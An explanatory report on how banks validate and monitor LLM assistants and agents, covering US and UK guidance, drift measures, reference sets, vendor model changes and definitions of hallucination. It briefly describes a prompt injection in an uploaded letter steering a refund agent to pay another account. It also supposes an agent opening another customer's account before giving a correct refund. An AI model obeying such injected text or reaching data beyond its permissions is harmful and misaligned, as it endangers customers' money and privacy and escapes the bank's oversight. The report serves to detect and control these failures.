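# Monitoring language models and AI agents in banks: hallucination, prompt injection and automated judges

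## How banks check their models, and where language models and agents fit

Model risk management is how a bank validates, monitors and governs the models it relies on. A traditional model takes in data and returns a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a card payment is fraudulent. American banks have managed such models under written supervisory guidance since 2011. The methods suit traditional models fairly well, because a bank can eventually compare a forecast with what happened.

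A large language model (LLM) is a model trained to continue text. Banks use LLMs to answer questions, summarise documents and choose actions. The output is text or an instruction to another program, and often no later event shows whether it was right. A bank that gives its staff or customers an LLM therefore has to work out how much of its existing practice for checking models still applies and what it must add.

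### From a credit score to a refund

Northmere, an imaginary bank with $40 billion in assets, scores loan applicants with a statistical model. Its customer assistant answers questions about fees, and the bank is testing a version that can issue refunds.

The credit-scoring model is a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several facts about a person into one probability. Northmere's analysts take past loans whose outcome the bank already knows and fit a weight to each fact. Suppose the fitted model uses only the number of payments the applicant missed in the past two years, *m*, and the share of her credit limit that she is using, *u*:

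p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4 + 0.8m + 2u

An applicant with one missed payment who uses half of her limit has z = −2.2, which gives a default probability of about 10%. Without the missed payment, z falls to −3 and the probability to about 5%. If Northmere refuses everyone above 8%, it refuses her because of the missed payment. The same inputs always give the same output, and an analyst can trace the refusal to a particular weight. Within a year or two, the bank knows how many of the people it accepted at each score defaulted. Real scorecards have many more inputs, and some banks use machine-learning methods that are much harder to interpret, but the output is still a number that the bank can check later.

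An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. These probabilities measure how likely a token is to come next, not how likely it is that a transfer costs $25. Because of the randomness, the same question can get differently worded answers on different days.

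Northmere's current price list was not in the text on which the developer trained the LLM, so the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which the system first fetches passages from a document store and the model answers from them. It runs as follows:

1. In advance, software cuts Northmere's fee schedules, account terms and help pages into passages. It converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
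2. A customer asks what it costs to send $2,000 to Germany. The software converts the question into a vector too and fetches the few passages whose vectors lie nearest.
3. The software assembles a prompt from the bank's standing instructions (for example, to answer only from the passages supplied), the fetched passages and the customer's question. The LLM receives all of this as one run of text.
4. The LLM continues that text. If the right passage is in the prompt, the likely continuation is that an international transfer costs $25 online and $40 in a branch.

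The trial version is an agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Suppose a customer complains that Northmere charged her $40 for an online transfer. The language model receives her message and a description of the available tools. It first outputs a line of structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Ordinary software runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model writes a closing message.

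The trace is the record of those steps. It lists what the agent read, which tools it called, and the parameters and results of each call. For this complaint, it might look like this:

| Step | Tool | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transaction lookup | Customer's account, last 30 days | $40 fee on an online transfer to Germany |
| 2 | Document search | "international transfer fee online" | Fee schedule: $25 online, $40 in branch |
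| 3 | Refund | Same account, $15 | Refund completed |
| 4 | Message | Explanation of the $15 refund | Message delivered |

A wrong answer from the fee assistant misleads a customer, whereas a wrong parameter at step 3 moves money and could send a refund to somebody else's account. The closing message could still read normally, so a reviewer who sees only that message would miss the error.

### What banks use them for

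The most detailed official figures come from the United Kingdom, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator, and published on October 26. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code, including LLMs) made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, according to DIGIT's news article *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The nearest figure for 2024 is 17%, the share of use cases that relied on foundation models, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The two categories overlap but are not identical, so the increase is approximate.

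Agents are common, but most have little freedom. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Agents supported decisions at 80% of the firms, executed actions within predefined rules at 46%, and needed a person's approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions in real time with limited human involvement.

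DIGIT reports that productivity and coding agents were the most common uses. Some 16% of firms had automated communication with customers, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% of firms reported using agents for each of executing trades, initiating payments and approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. Northmere's fee assistant would therefore belong to a growing minority, while its refund agent would come close to a kind of task that very few firms intend to give to agents.

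The respondents behind these numbers include insurers and investment firms as well as banks. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, and warns about comparisons with 2024. Use is also concentrated, with the top ten respondents accounting for 43% of all reported systems, according to Lewis Silkin's summary.

Surveys elsewhere give quite different figures for agents. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covers firms worldwide, 52% were experimenting with agents, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). In Hong Kong, a research institute found that 13% of financial institutions had implemented agents and 56% planned to, according to Zhou's *GenAI adoption in HK finance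 hits 90pc* (2026). Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions in July and August 2026 and found that 30% used agents and another 25% were running pilots. The institutions used them mainly for finding information, drafting, software development, operational workflows and some trading-related work, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. Differences in who answered and what they counted as an agent probably explain more of the range from 13% to 80% than real differences between places do.

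In a February 2026 speech, the European Central Bank (ECB) said that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form. This is the firmest official figure for banks alone, but also the least specific. It includes older systems such as the fraud models that the ECB described in November 2025, which raise alerts in real time for human investigators to follow up.

Agents that deal directly with customers are newer. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected the first consumer-facing applications to arrive "in earnest" early in 2026 (Reuters, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). She thought the new risk came mainly from how fast such systems can act.

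### How validation works

The American guidance dates from April 2011, when it was issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. A third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. The guidance was detailed. It called for a review of each model "at least annually" and gave boards specific duties, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell recounts in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

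On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with less prescriptive guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2 and the OCC numbers Bulletin 2026-13. It sets no fixed interval for validation. Banks are to match the depth of their checks to a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much the bank's decisions rely on its output. A model that a bank needs to meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than other models.

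The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which carries the text of SR 26-2, divides validation into three components. The first is conceptual soundness. Reviewers assess and document the model's design, including its assumptions and choice of data, and how its developers built and tested it. At Northmere, a reviewer would ask why the score uses those two facts and whether past borrowers resemble today's applicants. The agencies want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise and independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Where theory is of little help, they accept other evidence, such as a comparison with other models.

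Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Northmere might take 1,000 borrowers to whom the model gave about a 5% chance of default and count how many defaulted. It would expect about 50. If defaults are independent, chance alone would seldom push the count above 65, so 90 would point to a fault in the model or a change in the world. The bank would then consider adjusting the model, recalibrating it or building a new one.

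In the remaining component, ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Much of this work involves looking for drift, a change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs or outputs, or in the relation between them. If Northmere starts lending to students, for instance, the model will be used on applicants unlike those in its training data, and the bank can see that in the inputs well before any of the new loans default.

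The fee assistant fits this scheme badly. Northmere bought the LLM from a vendor and can't inspect how it learned to associate one phrase with another. Somebody also has to compare an answer about transfer fees with the fee schedule to see whether it was correct, because no later event, such as a default or repayment, will show this. The bank can still monitor the assistant, but it must first decide what to measure.

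In the British survey, third-party systems made up 39% of all systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. According to Legal 500, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms for highly material third-party systems. The American agencies ask for more with conventional models, describing it as sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor's model, monitor it and analyse its outcomes, even when the vendor doesn't share its code and data.

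### What the American guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 covers a narrower class of systems than SR 11-7 did. A "model" is now a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories. Northmere's credit score clearly qualifies. Its fee assistant is a doubtful case at best because it gives the customer a sentence, although one could argue that the probabilities an LLM computes at every step are quantitative estimates.

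In footnote 3, the agencies describe generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the guidance. The exclusion also covers an LLM that reads a loan file and returns a risk score from 1 to 100, even though its output is a number. AI models that are neither generative nor agentic remain in scope. If an agent calls Northmere's credit-scoring model as a tool, the guidance presumably still covers the scoring model but not the agent, though the agencies do not discuss such mixed systems.

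In the second half of footnote 3, the agencies write that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of suitable controls for any tool or system the guidance does not cover. Sullivan & Cromwell read this to mean that generative and agentic systems stay subject to the general expectations that apply to every bank. That seems right, but it gives Northmere very little to work with, since the footnote contains no test, threshold or frequency of review.

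The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they have unusually many or complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking. Even where it applies, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act when poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced that the three regulators planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC released a framework on the subject in November 2026.

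British banks had run into a similar difficulty in practice. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at roundtables in late 2025 said the traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. They thought its emphasis on how a model maps inputs to outputs was no longer tenable for more complex models. Some wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around what the whole system does. These remarks were unattributed and came from firms with an interest in faster deployment, but the technical complaint is sound.

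Monitoring of that kind means reading more answers and traces than Northmere's staff could get through. One proposed remedy is the LLM judge, a language model that testers instruct to grade another system's output or actions against written criteria. Many firms do not yet do routine monitoring by any method. In the 2026 British survey, 94% of full respondents had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about as many reported periodic reviews of their systems.

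## What drift and accuracy checks measure and what they miss

Northmere already checks its credit score for drift and compares the score's forecasts with later defaults. It could easily apply similar tools to the fee assistant, but whether the results would be useful depends on what the calculations measure.

### Drift in inputs, outputs and the relation between them

A model takes an input x and produces an output ŷ, which may differ from the true answer y. Input drift is a change in how often different values of x occur, for instance when more of Northmere's customers start asking about loans. Output drift is the same kind of change in ŷ, such as when the assistant starts declining more questions or writing longer answers. The relation between x and y can also change, so that the same x now has a different y. In a recession, for example, borrowers with one missed payment default more often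 than they did before. Similarly, if Northmere raises its overdraft fee from $20 to $30, the correct answer to a customer's question about that fee changes.

The names for these kinds of drift are less settled than the definitions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) follows common usage in calling a change in inputs "data drift" and a change in the relation "concept drift". In *Model Risk Management for LLMs*, a conference abstract on monitoring LLMs in banks, Gallagher and Kisiala call a change in the relation "prediction drift" and use "concept drift" for a change in outputs. A bank that buys a "concept drift" monitor should therefore ask which of these changes it measures.

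Northmere can measure the inputs, x, and the assistant's outputs, ŷ, from its own logs on the same day. It also needs the correct answers, y, to detect a change in the relation between x and y, but nobody records y for most conversations with the assistant.

### The population stability index

The usual measure of input drift in credit risk is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into bins, such as bands of income or score, and compares the share of cases in each bin now with the share when the bank built the model:

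PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is the expected share of a bin, a is its actual share, and the sum runs over all bins. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another, and the index is zero only if every share is unchanged.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and customary thresholds of the population stability index to a 1994 book by Lewis. The bank does nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. Yurdakul and Naranjo, writing in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, call these bands a rule of thumb and note that few studies have examined the index's statistical properties.

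Potgieter and colleagues object that the thresholds ignore sample size. In their simulations with 50 borrowers and ten equal bins, the index reached 0.25 about 24% of the time although nothing had changed. Such false alarms in small portfolios are a real problem. With 500 borrowers and a true index of 0.1, the index reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of runs. Potgieter and colleagues count this as a failure too, which seems harsh, since a true value of 0.1 is at the bottom of the "investigate" band and a good estimate of it should stay below 0.25.

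The index has carried over to language models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that commercial monitoring tools for LLMs have converged on the PSI for categories and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for continuous quantities such as answer length. Suppose Northmere sorts its assistant's questions by topic and gets this:

| Topic | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
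|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 50% | 48% | 0.0008 |
| Cards | 30% | 31% | 0.0003 |
| Loans | 20% | 21% | 0.0005 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0016 |

The index is about 0.002, which is too low to trigger an alert. To reach 0.10, the mix would have to move to something like 35% fees, 35% cards and 30% loans.

Now suppose that Northmere raised the overdraft fee on the first of the month and nobody replaced the fee schedule in the document store. The assistant fetches the old schedule and wrongly tells every customer who asks that an overdraft costs $20. There is no input drift, because customers are asking the same questions as last month, and no output drift, because the assistant is giving the same answers. Only the correct answer has changed, and neither drift calculation includes it.

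A more sensitive test would not help. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution. With 10,000 questions the product is about 16, well above the 5% cut-off of 6 for three bins. The test would therefore raise an alarm, and the analyst would end up investigating why slightly fewer people ask about fees.

### Back-testing

Back-testing is the form of outcomes analysis that checks a model's past forecasts, as in Northmere's count of defaults among borrowers with a 5% forecast. Its weakness is delay, because a bank that forecasts default over twelve months must wait twelve months to check the forecast, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Until then, the bank can monitor the model with stability measures such as the PSI.

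They list several limits of stability measures, even for scorecards. An index won't detect a cause outside the model, such as the skill of the person who makes a sales call. It also can't distinguish a new kind of customer from a quirk in the data. For example, if a new lender enters the market and runs credit enquiries on everybody for its marketing, every applicant has one more enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. And the size of the index doesn't show how inaccurate the forecasts now are.

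This is tolerable for a credit model, because a back-test eventually shows whether its predictions matched the outcomes. The bank usually has no such later check for the fee assistant, so it gets only the early hint.

### What embeddings can detect

CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), a blog post from a vendor of risk-management tools, makes the common complaint that generic monitoring of drift and accuracy doesn't catch failures in language models and agents. The post offers no measurements to support this claim, which is too broad if taken literally.

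Three topic bins are a crude measure, and a bank can do better by comparing embeddings, the vectors that the assistant uses to find passages. Questions on similar subjects have embeddings that are close together. Software can compare this month's embeddings with a reference month's and raise an alert when many questions fall in a region that used to be almost empty, so nobody has to think of the topic in advance.

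*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) tests text monitors on restaurant reviews. The researchers raised the share of reviews that mention ambiance from 52% to 88% and measured how long each monitor took to raise an alarm. The fastest monitor used a language model to track yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a review mentions ambiance. It was only slightly slower than a detector given the right question from the start. A monitor that used sample texts about ambiance to target the known change in advance was surprisingly slow. Embeddings seem better at detecting that something is new than at watching for a particular risk.

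That would be useful to Northmere if customers began asking about a savings account that the document store doesn't cover, since the assistant would probably answer badly. The overdraft failure is different because customers ask about overdrafts in the same words as before. The case against generic monitoring is stronger for failures like this, where the questions look ordinary.

### Accuracy without outcomes

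The bank has no recorded outcome against which to check most of the assistant's answers. Complaints provide an imperfect check on some of them. If the assistant tells a customer that the overdraft fee is $20 when it is $30, she may complain, but only if she goes overdrawn, notices the charge and remembers what the assistant told her.

A bank can still measure accuracy by writing its own test. This test, called a reference set, is a fixed list of questions with agreed answers, which the bank reruns to see whether quality has changed. If Northmere has 100 such questions and the assistant normally gets 96 right, including all five about overdrafts, a complete failure on overdrafts would lower the score to 91.

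This check works only if somebody corrects the agreed answers when the fee changes. If the staff who forgot to update the document store also forget to update the agreed answers, the assistant's outdated $20 will match the agreed $20 and the score will stay at 96. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), a practitioner's article, describes a similar problem, in which an answer can follow its source faithfully when the source itself is wrong.

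Testing each question in only one wording can also overstate how well a model performs. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a method for rewriting benchmark problems without changing the answer. A model may solve the original but fail the rewrite, which means its success depended on the phrasing. Northmere's customers won't phrase their questions as its testers did, so the bank should include several versions of each question and add real customer questions from its logs.

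Public benchmarks, the shared question sets developers use to compare models, are a poorer substitute. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) argues that no bank should approve an LLM system on benchmark scores alone. It is a position paper by practitioners at Prometeia, a financial consulting and software firm, based on their experience of validating such systems in financial institutions, and it reports no data.

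They mainly argue that benchmarks test a model rather than the whole system a bank deploys. Documents have to enter the store, the software has to split them and fetch the right passage, and the output may pass through filters before the customer reads it. An error at any of these steps can spoil the answer even if the model is excellent. Northmere's overdraft problem is an example. Public tests also can't include a bank's internal policies or its own products. Even FinBen and FinanceBench, which cover financial work, reduce it to fixed questions with reference answers, while real users ask ambiguous questions on incomplete evidence.

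The paper adds that a newer model can score higher and still behave worse in a particular system, for instance by refusing different requests or using tools less reliably. It recommends that banks treat a change of model, prompt or retrieval software as a controlled change and retest known failures and high-risk cases. To find the cause of a failure, it suggests rerunning the task with one component fixed or removed. If an assistant that gave the wrong overdraft fee gives the right one when testers supply the correct passage, the fault is in the documents or the retrieval.

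The reasoning is persuasive, and its modest conclusion needs little data. It is a weaker guide to how much banks lose by relying on benchmarks, because the paper includes no count of failures. It is also not an argument against running a reference set of the bank's own questions through the whole system, and the paper recommends test sets of this kind.

### Averages and rare errors

Suppose overdraft questions make up 3% of the assistant's traffic and it answered 96% of all questions correctly before the fee changed. After the change, accuracy falls to about 93%. If Northmere set its alert at 90%, the alert does not go off, even though about 300 of every 10,000 questions get a wrong price. A rarer but far more costly error, such as telling a customer that he can cancel a mortgage without charge, would not visibly change the average.

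An Informa Connect article gives an example of twenty generated narratives, where nineteen read well and one omits a required counterparty. The average quality is high, but the bank needed to find the one bad narrative. The article recommends reporting the worst cases and the frequency of breaches alongside the mean. Payzun and colleagues likewise ask for results by category.

Credit models have the same problem, and analysts deal with it by splitting the portfolio. If the bank tracked overdraft questions separately, it would immediately see 0% correct, whereas tracking all fee questions together would show a fall from 96% to about 90%, which somebody might attribute to chance. Splitting the average therefore helps most with errors the bank has already thought of, and a small sample may contain no examples of the others.

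### One hostile message

Drift checks can miss a prompt injection because they measure change across many inputs, and an attacker may need only one. Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as a message or as data and makes it depart from its operator's instructions. For example, a line in an uploaded letter could direct the refund agent to pay a different account. If the shares in the topic table come from 10,000 messages, moving one more message from "fees" to "cards" raises the index by only about 0.000015.

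A detector can compare each message with normal messages during the conversation, without waiting for a month of data. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) tests an embedding-based detector of this type. It flagged a change of course in 93% of the 316 dialogues that contained one, but also in 35% of the 84 that did not. With only 40 dialogues for tuning, it did no better than the paper's reference value for a useless detector.

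These figures come from conversations with fraudsters, so they don't apply directly to attacks on an LLM. They show that looking for unusual messages can find some hostile ones. But at a similar false-alarm rate, Northmere would have to stop or review a third of its ordinary conversations, and a patient attacker can write a message that looks ordinary. The objection still applies fully to the monthly drift report.

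### Changes at the vendor

A vendor can change the LLM behind Northmere's assistant while the bank's customers, documents and instructions stay the same. Monitoring the bank's inputs will not detect this change.

To see how often the models vendors serve change, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the network addresses at which vendors serve a model. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in each reply and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved models whose weights are public, and none of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed any. The team could not confirm the changes. Two vendors replied that they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. A bank that rents a fixed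 version from a large developer may see fewer changes than the average suggests.

Faults can have the same effect as deliberate changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, yet went undetected for weeks. If the developer can miss such a fault for that long, a bank that looks only at its own data has little chance of finding it.

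Rerunning a reference set detects changes to a model fairly well. In the 2025 experiments, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models and tried to tell them from the originals. One method was to ask each model 100 algebra questions and compare their accuracy. It scored 0.878 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The method that uses token probabilities scored 0.915, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Asking the algebra questions every hour would cost about $332 a year, a negligible amount for a bank, at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

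The algebra test compared the two models question by question. A bank that looks only at the total score will miss a change that improves ten answers and worsens ten others.

Token probabilities are much cheaper to monitor, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, returned them. The 2026 paper does without them by searching for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, even a tiny change in the model can then alter the pattern of replies. Both methods show that something changed but not whether answers about fees got worse, so the bank would still need to run its own questions after an alarm.

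The complaint about vendors therefore applies to drift checks on the bank's data, but mostly not to accuracy checks if the bank repeats those often enough.

### A right answer through a forbidden step

Suppose the refund agent opens another customer's account, notices the mismatch, opens the right one and refunds the correct $15. The closing message is accurate and the customer is satisfied. Any check that compares the final result with the right one will pass this run, although the agent read data it should not have. Payzun and colleagues make the general point that a correct-looking answer can hide unsafe steps.

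A bank could apply drift monitoring to an agent's trace by tracking how often the agent calls each tool. This is worth doing, but the customary thresholds are too high. If the share of conversations that end in a refund triples from 2% to 6%, the PSI for "refund" against "no refund" is only 0.046, less than half the level that would prompt an investigation. A count of account lookups also doesn't show whose account the agent opened. To check that, someone has to compare the parameters of each call with the agent's permissions.

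### Different answers to the same question

Informa Connect notes that traditional validation assumed a model would give the same answer each time it ran on the same input. LLMs can give different answers. Some of this variation comes from choosing each token at random, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how random the choice is. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T), so lowering T makes the top token more likely to be chosen. Some variation remains without random sampling, because vendors process many requests together and on different machines, which slightly changes the arithmetic.

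Random variation is the least damaging of these complaints, because it can be measured with statistics. The bank asks each question several times and reports the spread. In Informa Connect's example, the mean faithfulness is 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04 over twenty runs, against a threshold of 0.85. A single run is weak evidence, since an assistant that gets a question wrong one time in ten will usually pass. But variation is not itself an error, and a consistent answer can still be wrong, as when Northmere's assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee every time.

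### How well drift detectors catch falling quality

Few studies have measured whether drift detectors warn when an LLM system's answers get worse. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes drift monitoring in a service with hundreds of millions of users. The service's developers found that the features they track give some indication of user satisfaction, but they left studying the link to quality measured at run time for future work.

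The most direct test is in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026). Şenol built 100-turn conversations in which a user reports events, such as warehouse deliveries or budget entries, and at each turn asks a question with one exact answer. Three models each went through 30 conversations. With the whole conversation in the prompt, the models answered roughly 60% of the first five questions correctly, but only about 10% of those after turn 20. When software supplied a correct summary of the current state instead, accuracy after turn 20 was between 65% and 71%.

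Şenol also computed measures that need no correct answer, as a monitor in live use would have to. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, with the whole conversation in the prompt:

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Similarity in wording between repeated replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Absence of contradictions within a reply | 0.54 | 0.47 |
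| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The replies became more alike as accuracy fell. Once a model is using a wrong balance, it can produce coherent reasoning from it every time. Agreement between answers did fall, but slowly and mostly after accuracy had been lost.

Şenol then fed these measures to five standard drift detectors, with a target of no more than 5% false alarms. In conversations that kept their full history, the detectors caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns when they used measures other than accuracy. This was partly because quality began to fall at the first turn, so the detectors had no healthy period to use for comparison. A bank would have the same problem if it took its baseline from the first month of a system that was bad from the start.

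Removing that early collapse helped only somewhat. With the correct summary in the prompt, a rule that looked for contradictions signalled for one model in 11 of the 18 conversations with a real change and 6 of the 12 without one. For another model, it signalled in 16 of the 18 with a change and 3 of the 12 without.

A single conversation is also simply too short. If accuracy is p₀ before a change and p₁ after it, a threshold on the average of n independent answers can reliably detect only a drop of at least

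(1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √n

for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Starting from 80% accuracy, twenty answers from one conversation reveal a drop of about 24 points. Twenty answers from each of 18 conversations reveal one of about 5 points. Repeated looks at the data make these figures worse, but a bank with thousands of conversations a day can pool far more than 18.

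Şenol's models are not the strongest available, and his tasks resemble bookkeeping more than questions about fees. He also looked for decline within a conversation, whereas Northmere would mostly compare one month with another. His results are still evidence against treating smooth, consistent answers as a sign of quality. Pooling looked promising in his data when the detector tracked accuracy itself, which requires someone to judge which answers were right.

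## What counts as a hallucination in a bank's system

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the supplied sources do not support. This definition combines two standards, truth about the world and faithfulness. Faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support an answer's claims.

### Truth and faithfulness

An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the assistant correctly says that an online transfer to Germany costs $25 and adds that the money will arrive the same day. If the same-day claim is right but no retrieved passage supports it, it is true but unfaithful. The $20 overdraft fee is faithful but false because it matches a retrieved schedule that is out of date.

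Faithfulness is much easier to measure than truth. A reviewer needs only the answer and the passages to check it, so software can do much of the checking, but somebody has to know the current fee to tell whether the answer is true.

A true statement can count as a hallucination if the model produced it from patterns in its training text, because the bank then has no grounds for expecting the next such statement to be true. A sensible reviewer would still accept common knowledge, such as the fact that Germany uses the euro.

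Researchers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something the source doesn't contain, even something true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality, so a true addition would not count. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Korean benchmark for financial chatbots, uses "intrinsic" for unfaithful answers in general, including those with unsupported additions. A vendor that reports a low rate of intrinsic hallucinations could be using any of these definitions.

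### Contradicted, unsupported and ambiguous claims

An answer usually makes several claims, and a reviewer has to compare each one with the passages. If the schedule lists $25 and the answer gives $35, the passage contradicts the claim. If the answer includes a claim of same-day arrival and no passage mentions timing, the claim is unsupported.

Some claims are ambiguous because the passage has more than one reasonable reading. Suppose Northmere's help page says that transfers arrive "within two days", and on a Friday the assistant tells a customer to expect her money by Sunday. That is right if "days" means calendar days and wrong if it means business days. It makes sense to record such cases separately because the fix is to rewrite the page, which customers could also misread themselves.

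These labels are less clear-cut in practice. Cho and colleagues planted errors in dialogues and asked reviewers whether each error was of the intended type. The reviewers agreed 85% of the time. GPT-5, OpenAI's model from August 2025, still confused contradicted answers with unsupported ones.

A bank can also sort errors by subject. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) separate wrong names, wrong numbers, wrong periods and invented regulatory requirements, among other categories. They point out that a check that catches altered numbers but misses an invented legal obligation would give a false sense of coverage.

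### Where the error enters

In a retrieval failure, the document store contains the passage the assistant needs, but the software doesn't fetch it. In a generation failure, the passage is in the prompt and the model still gets the answer wrong. The outdated overdraft schedule is a fault in the documents themselves, so neither a better search nor a better model would correct it.

Retrieval is harder in conversation because customers leave things out. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant of Ryt Bank in Malaysia. In the paper's example, a customer asks about adding favourite payees and then asks, "How many can I save?" The system rewrites this as a full question about payees before it searches. If it took "save" to mean saving money, it would fetch the wrong passages and could then give an answer that is faithful to them but doesn't address the customer's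 question.

The best measurements of the two kinds of failure come from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, a benchmark of 7,500 questions about American companies' regulatory filings. In one test the researchers gave models the right passages, and in another the models had to work from whatever a search returned. These are the shares of fully correct answers, using the best of five search methods for each type of question:

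| Question | Human experts | GPT-5, right passages | GPT-5, searched passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one passage | 92% | 43% | 26% |
| Comparing companies | 83% | 44% | 11% |
| Following one company over several years | 86% | 44% | 19% |

The last two columns are only roughly comparable, because the search test used a smaller sample of questions and GPT-5 could also search the web in the other test. Jiang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. That is plausible for comparisons between companies, where even the best method found under 10% of the needed passages in its top ten results. On questions about one passage, however, GPT-5 scored 49 points below the experts even when given the right text, and having to search for the text lowered its score by only another 17 points.

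### Five hard cases

The definition is easy to apply to an invented fee but harder to apply to the following answers from Northmere's assistant:

| Answer | Facts | Hallucination? | Customer harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An overdraft costs $20." | The fee is $30, but the retrieved schedule says $20 | Yes, though it is faithful | Yes |
| "An online transfer costs $25", with a link to the card terms | The fee is right, but it comes from the fee schedule | Only the citation | Rarely |
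| "You will earn 4% on your savings." | The account pays 4% only on balances above $5,000 | Yes, if her balance is lower | Yes, if her balance is lower |
| "A safe-deposit box costs $60 this year." | The retrieved schedule lists $60 for 2025 and $75 for 2026 | Yes, by both standards | Yes |
| "I can't answer that." | The answer was in a retrieved passage | No | Sometimes |

Some researchers would disagree with the verdict in the overdraft case. Cho and colleagues report on a live financial chatbot whose reviewers classed errors from outdated reference documents separately from hallucinations. This helps the bank see what to fix, but a bank that reported only unfaithful answers would leave these errors out of its count. It is safer to count the answer as false and record the outdated document as the cause.

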